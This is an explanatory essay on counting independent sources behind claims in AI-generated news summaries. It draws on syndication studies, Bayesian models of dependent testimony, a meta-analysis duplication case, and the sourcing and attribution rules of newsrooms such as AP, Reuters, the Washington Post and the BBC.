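# Should AI summarizers tell readers how many independent sources stand behind a claim?

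## What is an independent source, and what does an AI summary leave out?

An AI summarizer is a system that uses a language model to compress published reports into a short answer or digest. News aggregators, search engines, chatbots and research assistants all offer such summaries. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that more than a billion people use AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results. The answers usually come with links, but readers can seldom tell from them whether several people vouched for a claim separately or one person did and everyone else copied.

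In an invented example, a news agency, which sells its stories to other publishers, quotes one unnamed transport ministry official who says that the ministry closed a bridge because of cracks. Twelve newspapers reprint the story, and a broadcaster rewrites it. A reporter from a local news site goes to the bridge and sees that it is closed.

That makes fifteen reports from fifteen outlets. An outlet is an organisation or site that publishes reports, and a report is a single published item that states a claim. Neither number is much reason to believe the claim about the cracks. To judge that claim, one has to trace it to its originating source, meaning the person, document, dataset or direct observation from which a claim first comes. The official is the only originating source for the cracks. The closure has two, the official and the reporter, who saw the blocked road herself. They are independent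 because each came to know of the closure without relying on the other or on a common third source. They would still be independent if the reporter drove there because she had read the agency's story, since she used it only to learn where to look.

The closure therefore has two independent sources, and the cause has one. The closure is corroborated, meaning that at least one further independent source supports it. The cause is a single-source claim, and would remain one even if two hundred newspapers repeated it. Apparent agreement among reports that all rest on one original source is a false consensus.

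These counts apply to individual claims, and a story usually contains several. "Sources: 2" at the foot of a summary of the bridge story would be right about the closure but wrong about the cracks, which have only one source. Even the sentence "the bridge is closed because of cracks" contains two claims that need separate counts. People who check AI answers for accuracy already work this way. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI answers about politics and current events, breaks each answer into claims that each contain a single verifiable assertion. A report can also be first-hand for one claim and second-hand for another. If the local reporter adds a line about the cracks, her source is the agency, so the count for the cause stays at one.

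The number of independent sources doesn't settle whether a claim is true. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a study of how news copying misleads language models, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) point out that ten independent reports can share an error and a lone report can be right. The unnamed official, for instance, may well have the inspection file.

### How reports come to depend on one another

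A copy is a report that repeats an earlier one without separate reporting, whether word for word, with edits or in new wording. Copying is common. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They labelled 150 of the matching pairs by the reason for the match, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news-agency story, like the twelve newspapers in the example. In 40, the outlets had the same owner and shared their content. Another 22 were licensed material that did not come from an agency, such as columns or stories from a public-radio network. Both these and the agency stories are examples of syndication, the licensed republication of someone else's report. Eight pairs reproduced the same press release or statement, and nearly all the rest were false matches, mostly login pages and other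 boilerplate. As Metales and colleagues remark, a casual reader would recognise only the agency copies as "the same story", although the other kinds of copy are no more independent.

These kinds overlap. Five newspapers in one group may all run the same agency story, and the link could then be called either agency copy or shared ownership. Two members of the team labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or each other's answers, and they chose the same label for 84. They agreed on all 100 about whether there was any real dependence. That is encouraging for counting sources, which requires only the second judgement. But most of those pairs were near-identical texts, and harder cases exist.

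Articles can share a source without copying one another, as when they all draw on the same press release. Suppose the ministry had issued a written statement about the cracks and ten outlets had each written it up. The ten articles might have hardly a sentence in common, but they would still have only one originating source.

The broadcaster's rewrite is hard for a different reason. A journalist who reworks an agency story usually adds something, perhaps the bridge's age or the number of cars that cross it each day. These additions may be good reporting with their own sources, and they make the piece look like separate work, but the claim about the cracks still depends on the official.

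If the broadcaster had phoned the official instead of rewriting the agency's story, it would have a fresh quotation, but the claim that the bridge has cracks would still have only one independent source. The second interview would be decent evidence that the official really says so, and would guard against the possibility that the agency misheard him. I suspect people are misled most often by the reverse case, where two officials in different offices have read the same engineer's memo and so count as only one source for the claim about the cracks.

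### Where a summary loses the official

An AI summarizer built on web search generally retrieves pages, selects passages from them, writes an answer and attaches links. This process can lose a claim's provenance, the record of where the claim came from and which reports it passed through.

Retrieval starts with more searches than the reader typed. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners, and gives the example of a question about a weedy lawn, for which the model also generates searches about herbicides and preventing weeds. A question about the bridge might lead to searches about cracks, detours and a reopening date. Google's ordinary ranking systems then supply the pages. Each page arrives as a document with its own address and outlet name, so the twelve reprints can arrive as twelve documents. The local reporter's site is small and may rank below all of them. If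 it isn't retrieved, the only corroboration is lost before the model starts writing.

Publishers' own choices could have the same effect. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. If the local site withholds its report and the newspapers don't withhold theirs, the system will have the copies but not the one report that adds a source.

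Next the system picks out the passages relevant to the question, including the sentence about the cracks. The words "according to an official who asked not to be named" may be two sentences further down, and the agency's credit is likely to be at the top or bottom of the page, away from both. Some reprints omit the credit. When Metales and colleagues imitated the way client newspapers edit agency copy, they removed the dateline and the credit, dropped the first line and cut the last 30% of the text. Even a summarizer that reads such a reprint accurately will find no mention of the agency.

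Attribution is most at risk when an assistant writes its answer, because phrases like "one official says" add words and a summary is meant to be short. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) catalogues errors that journalists at 22 public broadcasters found when they questioned four AI assistants in the summer of 2025. In two of the examples, Microsoft's Copilot took a real claim from a real article but left out whose claim it was. Asked what NATO does, it stated as fact that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra, who had said so. In another answer, it presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as settled, although several economists had disputed it.

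Sometimes an assistant keeps an attribution but names the wrong source. Copilot credited a finding about climate change and forest fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the German broadcaster's news service, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" above material that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies and credited to them in its byline. In the bridge example, the equivalent would be "according to the *Evening Post*", which is true in the sense that the *Evening Post* printed the claim.

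Finally, any of the twelve reprints is a correct link for the sentence about the cracks, since they all contain it, and a system that aims for variety has reason to show several. Google explains in *AI features and your website* that its models identify more supporting pages while they generate the answer, in order to display "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links". On that description, a link may lead to a page that happens to agree with the sentence rather than the page the model based it on. The links may also lead to several different websites that all bought the same story.

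The citation count (the number of links or outlets that a summary lists) can therefore differ greatly from the independent-source count (the number of independent sources behind a particular claim). Yezza and colleagues describe a Perplexity answer about an earthquake in Myanmar that listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in its text. They also describe an answer about bird flu in which Google's Gemini cited eight sources for a single list of symptoms. Most of the links in that answer led to pages from the US Centers for Disease Control, and one of those pages alone covered all the main symptoms.

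### Citation and corroboration

A citation shows where a sentence was found, or at least where a reader can find it. Corroboration concerns how many separate ways there were of knowing that the sentence is true. The two are easy to confuse, and the companies' own wording makes this easier. Under the heading "Corroborating web results", Google explains that it designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support. The claim about the cracks would easily pass that test because a dozen respectable newspapers reported it, even though they all relied on the same official.

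The test is still useful, because language models sometimes invent things and a good citation rules that out. Yezza and colleagues record a case in which Perplexity claimed that the German news site Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited contained no such description. A reader who opened the page could have caught the error. Opening a reprint of the bridge story would show that the summarizer did not make up the cracks, but not whether the official was right about them.

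Researchers also treat separate places to look as if they were independent sources. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) starts from the observation that professional fact-checkers rely on corroboration across independent sources. Its system checks each claim in a summary against the summarized article, Wikipedia and the open web, with two language models as a jury. But all three may repeat the same original report. In the cracks example, the article could be one reprint, the Wikipedia entry could cite another and the web search could return the other ten. This matters less for the summaries Xie and Ni test, which contain small factual errors, because any reprint is enough to reveal an error such as a wrong date.

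Evaluations can also miss whether sources are independent. The source-quality score of Wilde and colleagues uses two facts about each source that an AI answer cites: its type (journalistic, scholarly, commercial and so on) and whether it is a state-controlled outlet. Both matter, but an answer that links two newspaper reprints would score the same as one that links the agency's report and the local reporter's story, even though only the second answer gives two independent sources for the closure. A developer who tuned a product to that score would have no incentive to look for the local reporter's story.

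### A count, a description or the links

People tend to give one of three answers to whether an AI summarizer should tell readers how many independent sources support a claim.

The most direct approach is to show the number: "Closure: two independent sources. Cause: one." Readers can see at a glance that the cause is the weak point of the story. But the system has to trace every report to its origin and detect every disguised copy, and when it fails, readers get a wrong number that looks precise. The number also leaves out who the sources are, so an engineer who inspected the bridge counts the same as a man who heard about it in a café.

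A summarizer could instead describe the sourcing: "A local reporter saw that the bridge is closed. One unnamed ministry official said it has cracks, and other outlets reprinted that account." This takes more room, but it shows readers that the claim about cracks comes from one official, and the system can write it without classifying all fifteen reports. Yezza and colleagues ask for something similar when they list dropping an agency credit as a separate error. A label can describe sourcing more briefly. According to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*, Google is expanding its "Highly Cited" label, which marks original reporting that other outlets often refer to. In the bridge story, the label might go to the agency's report and so direct readers to the origin of the claim. But it wouldn't show that the agency had spoken to only one person,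 and readers who don't know what "highly cited" means could easily mistake it for corroboration.

The remaining option is to rely on the links, which is close to current practice. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises readers to check important information in more than one place and to click through to the supporting pages. Google has been making that easier. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, from May 2026, shows a pop-up preview of a linked site inside an AI answer. Regulation also encourages this approach. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with rules that include proper attribution of publishers' content. Proper attribution would be fair to the twelve newspapers, but the reader still wouldn't know about the official.

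A reasonable argument for providing only links is that links don't indicate whether sources are independent, so they can't be wrong about it. But a reader who follows the help page's advice to check in more than one place may open three reprints of the story about the cracks and read the same official's account three times. Unless one of the papers kept the agency's credit, she may have no way of knowing that.

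## How much more believable does a second source make a claim?

Three reprints of the bridge story give a reader no more reason to believe the bridge has cracks than one reprint does. It's harder to say how much a second report adds if it might be a copy, or if an editor made a phone call to check the story before reprinting it. Probability theory can give figures for these cases too, at least for an ideal reasoner, though real readers may not reason this way.

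Suppose that before reading anything, she thought there was a 20% chance of cracks. Her prior odds were then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that the official would report cracks with probability 0.8 if there were any, and with probability 0.2 if there were none. The report is then 0.8/0.2, or 4, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the new odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio: 0.25 × 4 = 1. Odds of 1 mean that after one report she should be 50% sure.

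Now an engineer who has never spoken to the official inspects the bridge and also reports cracks. If she is as trustworthy as he is, the odds go up by another factor of 4, and the reader should be 80% sure. A third independent report would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann derive a general formula for this in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*. If *a* is the prior probability and *x* is the inverse of the likelihood ratio (here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25), then the probability after *n* independent, equally reliable reports of the same thing is a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ). With a = 0.2 and n = 3, the formula again gives 94%. A source who flips a coin to decide what to say has an *x* of 1, so any number of such sources does not change the probability.

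In this model, two reports are independent if, once the truth is fixed, one doesn't make the other more likely. Two people who look at the same bridge can be independent even though they will usually agree about it. If the engineer mistakes a rust stain for a crack, the official is more likely to be wrong if he got his information from her, but not if he inspected the bridge himself.

### Copies and possible copies

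A newspaper that reprints everything the agency sends will print the story about the cracks whether or not it is true. The reprint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/1 and doesn't change the odds, so a reader who starts at 50% is still at 50% after three such reprints.

A reprint can add no support for a claim even when the newspaper chooses which stories to run. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that a second expert's agreement adds support only if, given that the first expert believes the claim, the second is more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Otherwise, he calls the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first. A newspaper that runs 40% of the agency's stories, depending on how much space it has to fill, is a reflector in this sense. It is as likely to run a false story as a true one, so its ratio is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1.

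Usually the reader doesn't know whether the second outlet copied. Let *c* be the probability that it copies without checking, and suppose that otherwise it does its own reporting, with the same 0.8 and 0.2 as before. If the claim is true, the outlet repeats it with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.8. If the claim is false, it repeats it with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.2. The likelihood ratio of the second report is therefore

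(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2).

For c = 0.5 this is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which takes the reader from 50% to 60%.

| Chance that the second outlet copied | Its likelihood ratio | Belief after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

The figure in the middle row is below 65%, the midpoint between 50% and 80%, because agreement is itself evidence of copying. A copier always agrees, while an independent outlet would agree only half the time, given how unsure the reader still was after the first report. Seeing the two reports agree therefore raises the chance that the second is a copy from a half to two thirds. Even a 20% chance of copying removes a third of what the second report would otherwise have added.

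The text of two reports can't always show whether one copied the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a study of AI systems that pool reports from many agents, proves this for a simple case. Two reports, each right 70% of the time, both answer yes to a question that started at even odds. The probability that the answer is yes is 70% if one report is a copy of the other, and about 84.5% if they are independent. The texts could be identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the texts must give the same answer in both and be off by at least seven percentage points in one. In practice there are clues, such as shared errors, which the model in *Data Fusion* (2015) uses to infer copying, but they only change the probability that an outlet copied.

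### When a dependent report still adds something

Goldman's comparison also shows when a reprint makes a claim more believable. He describes two ways a second person's agreement can add support. She may have reached her belief independently of the first person, as separate eyewitnesses do, or she may have started from the first person's reasons, looked for objections he had missed, and found that none held up.

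An editor can make a reprint count as further evidence by checking the story first. Suppose that before reprinting the bridge story, she asks the agency what post the official holds and whether he would have seen an inspection report, and drops the story if the answers are poor. If she would let through 90% of true stories of this kind and 45% of false ones, her reprint has a ratio of 2, and a reader who gave the claim a 50% chance can raise that to 67%. But the claim still comes from one official, so the independent-source count stays at one and doesn't reflect her check.

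Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt for real reprints, because even an editor who checks nothing has chosen which agency to subscribe to, and a reader who knows nothing about the agency learns a little from that choice. But she learns much less from the tenth newspaper's subscription than from the first.

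Dependent reports also help guard against errors in transmission. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends who both predict a thunderstorm, each relying on a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. The friends can also make mistakes, and the figures imply that each relays the forecast correctly 80% of the time. The first friend's report raises the chance of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's agreement raises it to 82% if he heard a separate forecast, and to 76% if he heard the same one, because his agreement makes it less likely that the first friend misheard.

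No matter how many friends heard that one forecast, their reports can't raise the probability above 80%, because the forecast itself is no better than that. Bara gives the general result that reports derived from a body of evidence can't together contain more information than the evidence did. In the bridge story, a second interview with the official would at best leave the reader as well informed as if she had talked to him herself.

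Bovens and Hartmann (2002) reach a more favorable result in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They consider a scientist unsure whether her instrument works, and their model assumes it is either perfectly reliable or gives answers at random. With their illustrative values, one positive result raises her confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. On the same assumptions, a second positive result would raise it to 70% if it came from a different instrument and to 67% if it came from the same one. The repeat raises her confidence nearly as much because an instrument that answers at random is less likely to give a positive result twice, so consistency is some evidence that it works. Pilditch and colleagues point out that the repeat is the better choice for some levels of reliability.

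An official does not become much more credible by repeating himself, because if he has misread a memo or is lying, he will give the same wrong answer to everybody who calls. The broken instrument in the model, by contrast, picks a fresh random answer each time. The later paper *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that the earlier results cover only instruments that are perfectly reliable or completely uninformative, and it models both reliability and unreliability differently.

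Dependence can sometimes make reports more informative. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that this can happen when only some of the reports are in, or when they contradict each other. For example, a newspaper that normally prints whatever a news agency sends might well have a strong reason for contradicting it. But in the ordinary case, where several outlets all say the same thing, dependence generally makes their reports redundant.

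### Why ten sources can be worth less than two

The examples so far concern claims that are either true or false. When sources give numbers, a simple formula shows how much their dependence reduces the information they provide.

Suppose ten outlets each estimate how many weeks the bridge will stay closed. Part of each outlet's error comes from a ministry briefing that they all attended, and part is its own. If someone averages the ten estimates, the separate errors tend to cancel out, but the shared error remains. Let *v* be the variance of each estimate's error (a measure of its typical size) and *r* the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of *m* independent estimates would have an error variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective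 number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten sources with a correlation *r* of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred would count as 1.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such ceilings and found that they "tend to be remarkably low". In Bara's version of the model, *r* is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source.

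The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that all the sources are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. The bridge story violates the last assumption because the twelve reprints are perfectly correlated with one another but hardly at all with the local reporter, so no single value of *r* describes the whole set. Using the formula also requires knowing *r*, which nobody really does for news outlets.

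For yes-or-no reports, the formula is only an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the exact answer for sources that issue three reports each, with every report right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports, whereas the formula gives 1.875. Compared with the first report, the second adds about half as much and the third less than a fifth. The difference between the exact value and the formula is small in practice. On a question that starts at even odds, the exact value raises belief to 74% and the formula to 76%, while treating the three reports as independent would raise it to 86%.

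Shao and colleagues also compare simple counting rules on cases with two sources and three reports from each. One rule counts all six reports as independent. Another gives each source a single vote, decided by the majority of its reports. They score each rule by its average squared distance from the exact probability, so lower is better. At a correlation of 0.3, counting every report scores 0.0092 and one vote per source scores 0.0052. At 0.6, the scores are 0.0209 and 0.0012. Counting every report scores better only when the reports are independent (0 against 0.0188). This is a decent argument for counting sources instead of reports, even though one vote per source discards some information. Counting sources does require knowing which reports belong to which source.

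Ignoring dependence between reports mainly produces overconfidence. Bara ran a simulation in which half of each report's error variance came from a shared source, as in the example with *r* = 0.5. Ranges computed as if the reports were independent should have contained the true value 95% of the time. They did with one report, but with 32 reports from the same source they contained it only 38% of the time.

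### Counting the same patients twice

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured how much duplicate reports inflated the evidence on ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting after surgery. Researchers evaluate such drugs by meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials on the assumption that each trial has different patients. While reviewing the evidence, the team noticed that one large trial had been published three times. They searched for more duplicates and found that nine trials accounted for 23 of the 84 published reports. Counting every report separately gave 11,980 patients treated with the drug, when the real number was 8,645.

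The duplicates were hard to spot. None clearly cross-referenced the report it duplicated. In four pairs, the two reports on the same trial had no author in common. Other duplicates gave a different number of patients, described a different anaesthetic or mixed in data from another trial. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the authors, some of whom never answered, and the manufacturer's list of trials didn't separate originals from duplicates. A standard textbook and a widely cited review had used both originals and duplicates.

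The most duplicated comparison was between a 4 mg intravenous dose and a placebo. In the 19 original reports, doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to prevent vomiting in one who would otherwise have vomited. Adding six duplicates lowered the figure to 4.9, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a 23% overestimate of the drug's efficacy. The duplicates made the drug appear to prevent vomiting in about 20 of every 100 patients instead of 16.

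Double counting shifted the estimate because the duplicated trials were the most favourable ones. The three trials that appeared more than once had a figure of 3.9, against 9.5 for the 16 that appeared only once. If the duplicated trials had been typical, the estimate would have stayed roughly the same, with a margin of error that was too narrow. Instead, the duplicates made the estimate wrong and also made it look more precise. The 95% confidence interval shrank from between 5.3 and 7.9 to between 4.4 and 5.6, which excludes the 6.4 from the originals.

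The 23% figure comes from trials of a single drug, and the manufacturer apparently sponsored all nine duplicated trials, so there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. But the same thing could easily happen in news. If outlets prefer to reprint the more dramatic of two accounts, anyone who counts reports will lean towards the dramatic one and be too sure of it.

### Strong sources and weak ones

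Likelihood ratios also show why a source count can mislead when it treats strong and weak sources alike. Suppose the ministry is suing the contractor who built the bridge and reports the inspection results in a court filing. Ministries rarely invent inspection results in court, so the filing might have a likelihood ratio of 50. It alone would raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to about 93%. Two independent passers-by who thought they saw cracks, with a ratio of 2 each, would raise it only to 50%. It would take six such passers-by to provide stronger evidence than the filing. A display that showed "one source" for the filing and "two sources" for the passers-by would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

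Goldman reaches the same conclusion about disagreements between experts. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and depend less on each other. For example, he argues that a layperson shouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there are more creationists. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

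*Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021) discusses a family of proofs that, under certain conditions, agreement between independent reports can't raise the probability of a claim. The usual reading is that each report has to be some evidence on its own before agreement can help. Poston argues that the proofs have limits, but their warning still applies to a plain count of sources, which would treat ten independent guesses as ten independent sources even though the guesses carry no weight.

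The count also omits how plausible the claim was to begin with. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise a claim's probability from 20% to 80%, but from 1% to only 14%. Strange claims don't always need more sources, though. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) examines "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses make an unlikely story more credible than a likelier one.

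Agreement between two independent sources can be especially strong evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose that exactly one of a city's ten bridges is closed, and each bridge is equally likely to be the one. Two independent sources, each right 80% of the time and otherwise equally likely to name any of the nine open bridges, both name the seventh bridge. The probability that it is closed rises from 10% to above 99%. If the same sources had agreed on a yes-or-no question that started at 50%, the probability would have risen to only 94%. Two mistaken sources are much less likely to name the same wrong bridge than to give the same wrong yes-or-no answer. An outlet that copied the first source would also have named the seventh bridge, so the agreement is strong evidence only once someone has ruled out copying.

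These calculations are all harder for someone who reads only an AI summary, because the summarizer has already combined the reports. Pilditch and colleagues consider a similar problem in a version of the thunderstorm story where you hear only from a third friend, Danny, who has talked to the other two. How far you trust Danny ought to depend on whether the other two heard the same forecast. But the researchers show that the usual Bayesian model can't determine how far to trust him. Whoever builds the model has to specify by hand how Danny's reports reflect the overlap, which the model was supposed to calculate.

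Pilditch and colleagues suggest that people should pass on more detail. A listener who hears from three neighbours that someone saw a bear may well count three sightings, but she can tell there was only one if each neighbour says that John saw it on Tuesday at 10 pm.

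## How do journalists and analysts decide that a claim is confirmed?

A reporter who has heard about the cracks from one ministry official has to decide whether that is enough to publish. Many people assume one source is too few because they have heard that journalists need two for everything. That belief probably owes a lot to a narrower rule used in the Watergate investigation. In *All the President's Men* (1974), the reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein describe an unwritten rule that they wouldn't print an accusation of likely criminal conduct until two sources had confirmed it.

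Some newsrooms set a fixed minimum. Michel Cormier, a news executive at the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada, told a parliamentary committee that his journalists never rely on one confidential source and need at least two (openparliament.ca, 2017). Other newsrooms are less strict. A writer for the Canadian Journalism Foundation checked several large news organisations' codes and found them "not precise about the two source rule". Doug Clifton, then the editor of Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, told the journalism institute Poynter (2005) that the rule makes a lot of sense but that a single source is sometimes trustworthy enough.

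The written rules mostly depend on whether the source will be named. The Associated Press (AP, 2024), one of the largest news agencies, tells its reporters to attribute anything that someone could reasonably dispute, but it routinely requires more than one source only when a source insists on anonymity. If the official agrees to be named, AP can report the cracks on his word alone, as long as it attributes the claim to him.

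Other organisations encourage a second source more generally but don't require one. Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, advises journalists to cross-check wherever possible because two or more sources are better than one. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines tell its journalists to be reluctant to rely on a single source, and to prefer a named one when they do use one.

### When one source is enough

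All of these organisations allow exceptions, even for anonymous sources. Under its ethics policy as of 2020, The Washington Post prefers at least two sources for facts that depend on confidential informants, but senior editors can approve one. The BBC's 2009 guidance for its news website staff allowed a single source for breaking news, under certain conditions.

| Organisation | When one source is enough | Who decides | What readers should learn |
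|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, anonymous sources | Rarely: an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question | A news manager who knows the source's identity | Why the source is credible and wants anonymity, and the motive if relevant |
| Reuters, anonymous sources | In exceptional cases: a trusted source has direct knowledge | Editors, under a special authorisation procedure | As much context about the source as possible, and what Reuters doesn't know |
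| The Washington Post, anonymous sources | When the source is reliable and has a good basis for the information | The executive editor, the managing editor and the department head, after deliberation | As much as possible about why the source deserves confidence |
| BBC news website, 2009, any source | For breaking news, with clear attribution | Usually a senior journalist or a specialist | Who the source is, and that there is no confirmation |

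Each of these exceptions requires editors to judge the person rather than count sources. A 2008 edition of the Reuters handbook shows how they did this. A lone anonymous source had to be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official representative. The reporter's supervisor considered both the source's track record and the reporter's. Reuters also ranked unnamed sources by strength, with people who had real authority over the matter at the top. A foreign minister, for example, counted as authoritative on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance. On that scale, the ministry's head of bridge inspections might have been enough to confirm the cracks, while an official who works on airport noise would not.

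This resembles reasoning with likelihood ratios, in which one strong source can outweigh several weak ones, except that editors don't use numbers. It also depends heavily on their discretion. More senior people get involved in more consequential stories, and Poynter (2016) reported that the *New York Times* had tightened its rules to require a top editor's approval for anonymous sourcing. Readers don't see this process, so they can't tell whether a story that cites one unnamed official went through hours of argument among editors or almost none.

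### What makes the second source independent

The rules contain little about independence. The Post wants its two sources to be "independent of each other" but doesn't define the phrase. In its main statement, AP asks only for "more than one source", although its explanation for the public, *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, adds that the sources should be independent.

AP, Reuters and the Post all require, or at least strongly prefer, that anonymous sources have direct knowledge, which does much to ensure that the sources are independent. If two people each saw the cracks for themselves, neither can be repeating the other. The requirement is weaker when the sources' direct knowledge is of a document, since two officials who read the same engineer's memo could both truthfully claim direct knowledge of what it says. A reporter can find this out by asking each official how he knows.

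The Post also lets a relevant document serve as the second source. Suppose the official says that an inspection found cracks, and the reporter then obtains the inspection report. If the official learned about the cracks from that report, it shows that he was honest and read it correctly. But it can't correct the engineer's mistakes, so there is still only one original source for the cracks. A repair invoice from a contractor who had found the cracks on his own would be a second. Either document makes the story safer to print, and either would probably count under the Post's rule.

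In 2008, Reuters told reporters to assume that every source has a motive, to seek at least one source from each side of a dispute, and to look for knowledgeable third parties, such as a banker who knows the industry but isn't working on the deal. Opponents are unlikely to tell the same convenient lie, but they can still share a mistake, for instance if both sides in a dispute over a bridge rely on the same faulty measurement.

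### What newsrooms owe the reader

Editors often know far more about a source than they can print, so the rules focus on how to describe a source without naming them. AP bans "a source" on its own and wants a description such as "a senior official in the British Foreign Office". The Washington Post gives the example of "sources on the governor's staff who disagree with his policy", which shows both how the sources know and what they might want. *Washington Post note on use of confidential sources* (2004) adds that if sources have a self-interested motive, readers should learn what it is.

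A Canadian Journalism Foundation article cites a well-known case in which a source's motive mattered. Before the Iraq war, Judith Miller of the *New York Times* based stories about weapons of mass destruction on a source who was heavily invested in regime change. The newspaper later admitted that it had perhaps relied too heavily on a single source.

Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one, and the Post's memo has the same rule. So the plural in a Reuters story should mean at least two people. A summary can easily lose this distinction by changing "one official said" to "officials said", and no one may notice that the claim now appears to have more than one source.

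AP also requires reporters to put the attribution in the same sentence as the first use of the information, just before or just after it, and to repeat it later unless the source is perfectly clear from the context. A program that extracts single sentences from an AP story therefore has a fair chance of capturing the source along with the first use of the information.

### Why a reprint is not a confirmation

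Newspapers that buy an agency's story, like the twelve in the bridge example, generally don't phone the ministry themselves. They pay the agency so that they don't have to report everything themselves, and checking each story would defeat the purpose.

Corrections rules reflect this dependence. When AP corrects an error from a previous day, it asks subscribers that used the wrong information to carry the correction. The Post tells its editors not to blame individual reporters in a correction, but lets them attribute a mistake to "a trusted source", such as a wire service. Courts in many US states have also protected newspapers that reprinted a reputable agency's story without reason to doubt it, under a "wire service defence" that dates from a 1933 Florida case, *Layne v. Tribune*.

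Editors don't trust every agency equally, and their trust can depend on the correspondent or the kind of report as well as the agency's name. In guidance for its website, the BBC suggested that the Africa editor may know and trust the Agence France-Presse correspondent in Senegal. It said that BBC correspondents were reliable enough to be a single source, as was an AP report on a White House statement. Other reports from a single agency needed great care and clear attribution. The BBC also told its staff that some state-linked agencies, such as China's Xinhua and Turkey's Anatolia, had "quite a high credibility rating" and that others were less credible.

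Publishing agency copy therefore shows that an editor trusts the agency, but not that anyone has checked the story again. The BBC guidance mentions that its editors might trust a Reuters correspondent more because they know he is also the BBC's stringer, a freelancer who reports for it regularly. That is a good reason to trust him, but it also means that a Reuters story and a BBC story from the same town may both come from him.

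News agencies are cautious about other outlets' scoops. Before AP picks up another outlet's anonymous material, its reporters must try to get the information on the record or at least confirm it themselves. If AP uses the material, it must credit the outlet and pass on its description of the source. In its 2008 handbook, Reuters told journalists to make every effort to check such stories and to tell readers if they had tried and failed. It made an exception for reports that were already moving financial markets, because traders needed to know quickly why prices were changing. Reuters journalists could then quote a competitor at once, provided they had seen the report themselves and said it was unconfirmed.

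These rules produce two kinds of follow-up story that can look alike in a list of links. In one, Reuters repeats a newspaper's claim and credits the newspaper. In the other, Reuters has found its own sources for the claim. The text normally shows which kind it is, with a phrase such as "the newspaper reported" or "two people familiar with the matter told Reuters". The two people may include the newspaper's original source, so even the second phrase leaves some doubt about whether the confirmation is independent.

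### One story, many publications

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have an explicit rule for reprints. A subject normally qualifies for its own article only if several independent publications have covered it in some depth, so people who want an article have a reason to add many links. Under the site's notability guideline, a story published in many newspapers is still one work, even if some versions have small changes or a different headline. Even separately written articles may not count as several if they rely on the same sources and merely restate the same information. The guideline on reliable sources applies this to news agencies and treats all copies of a wire story as essentially a single source.

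This rule is very close to counting originating sources. Under it, the twelve newspapers and the broadcaster would add nothing to the agency's story as grounds for an article about the bridge. But Wikipedia's editors apply the rule by hand, mainly when they argue over whether an article should exist, and readers don't see the result. A sentence in an article may still have three footnotes that all lead to copies of the same story.

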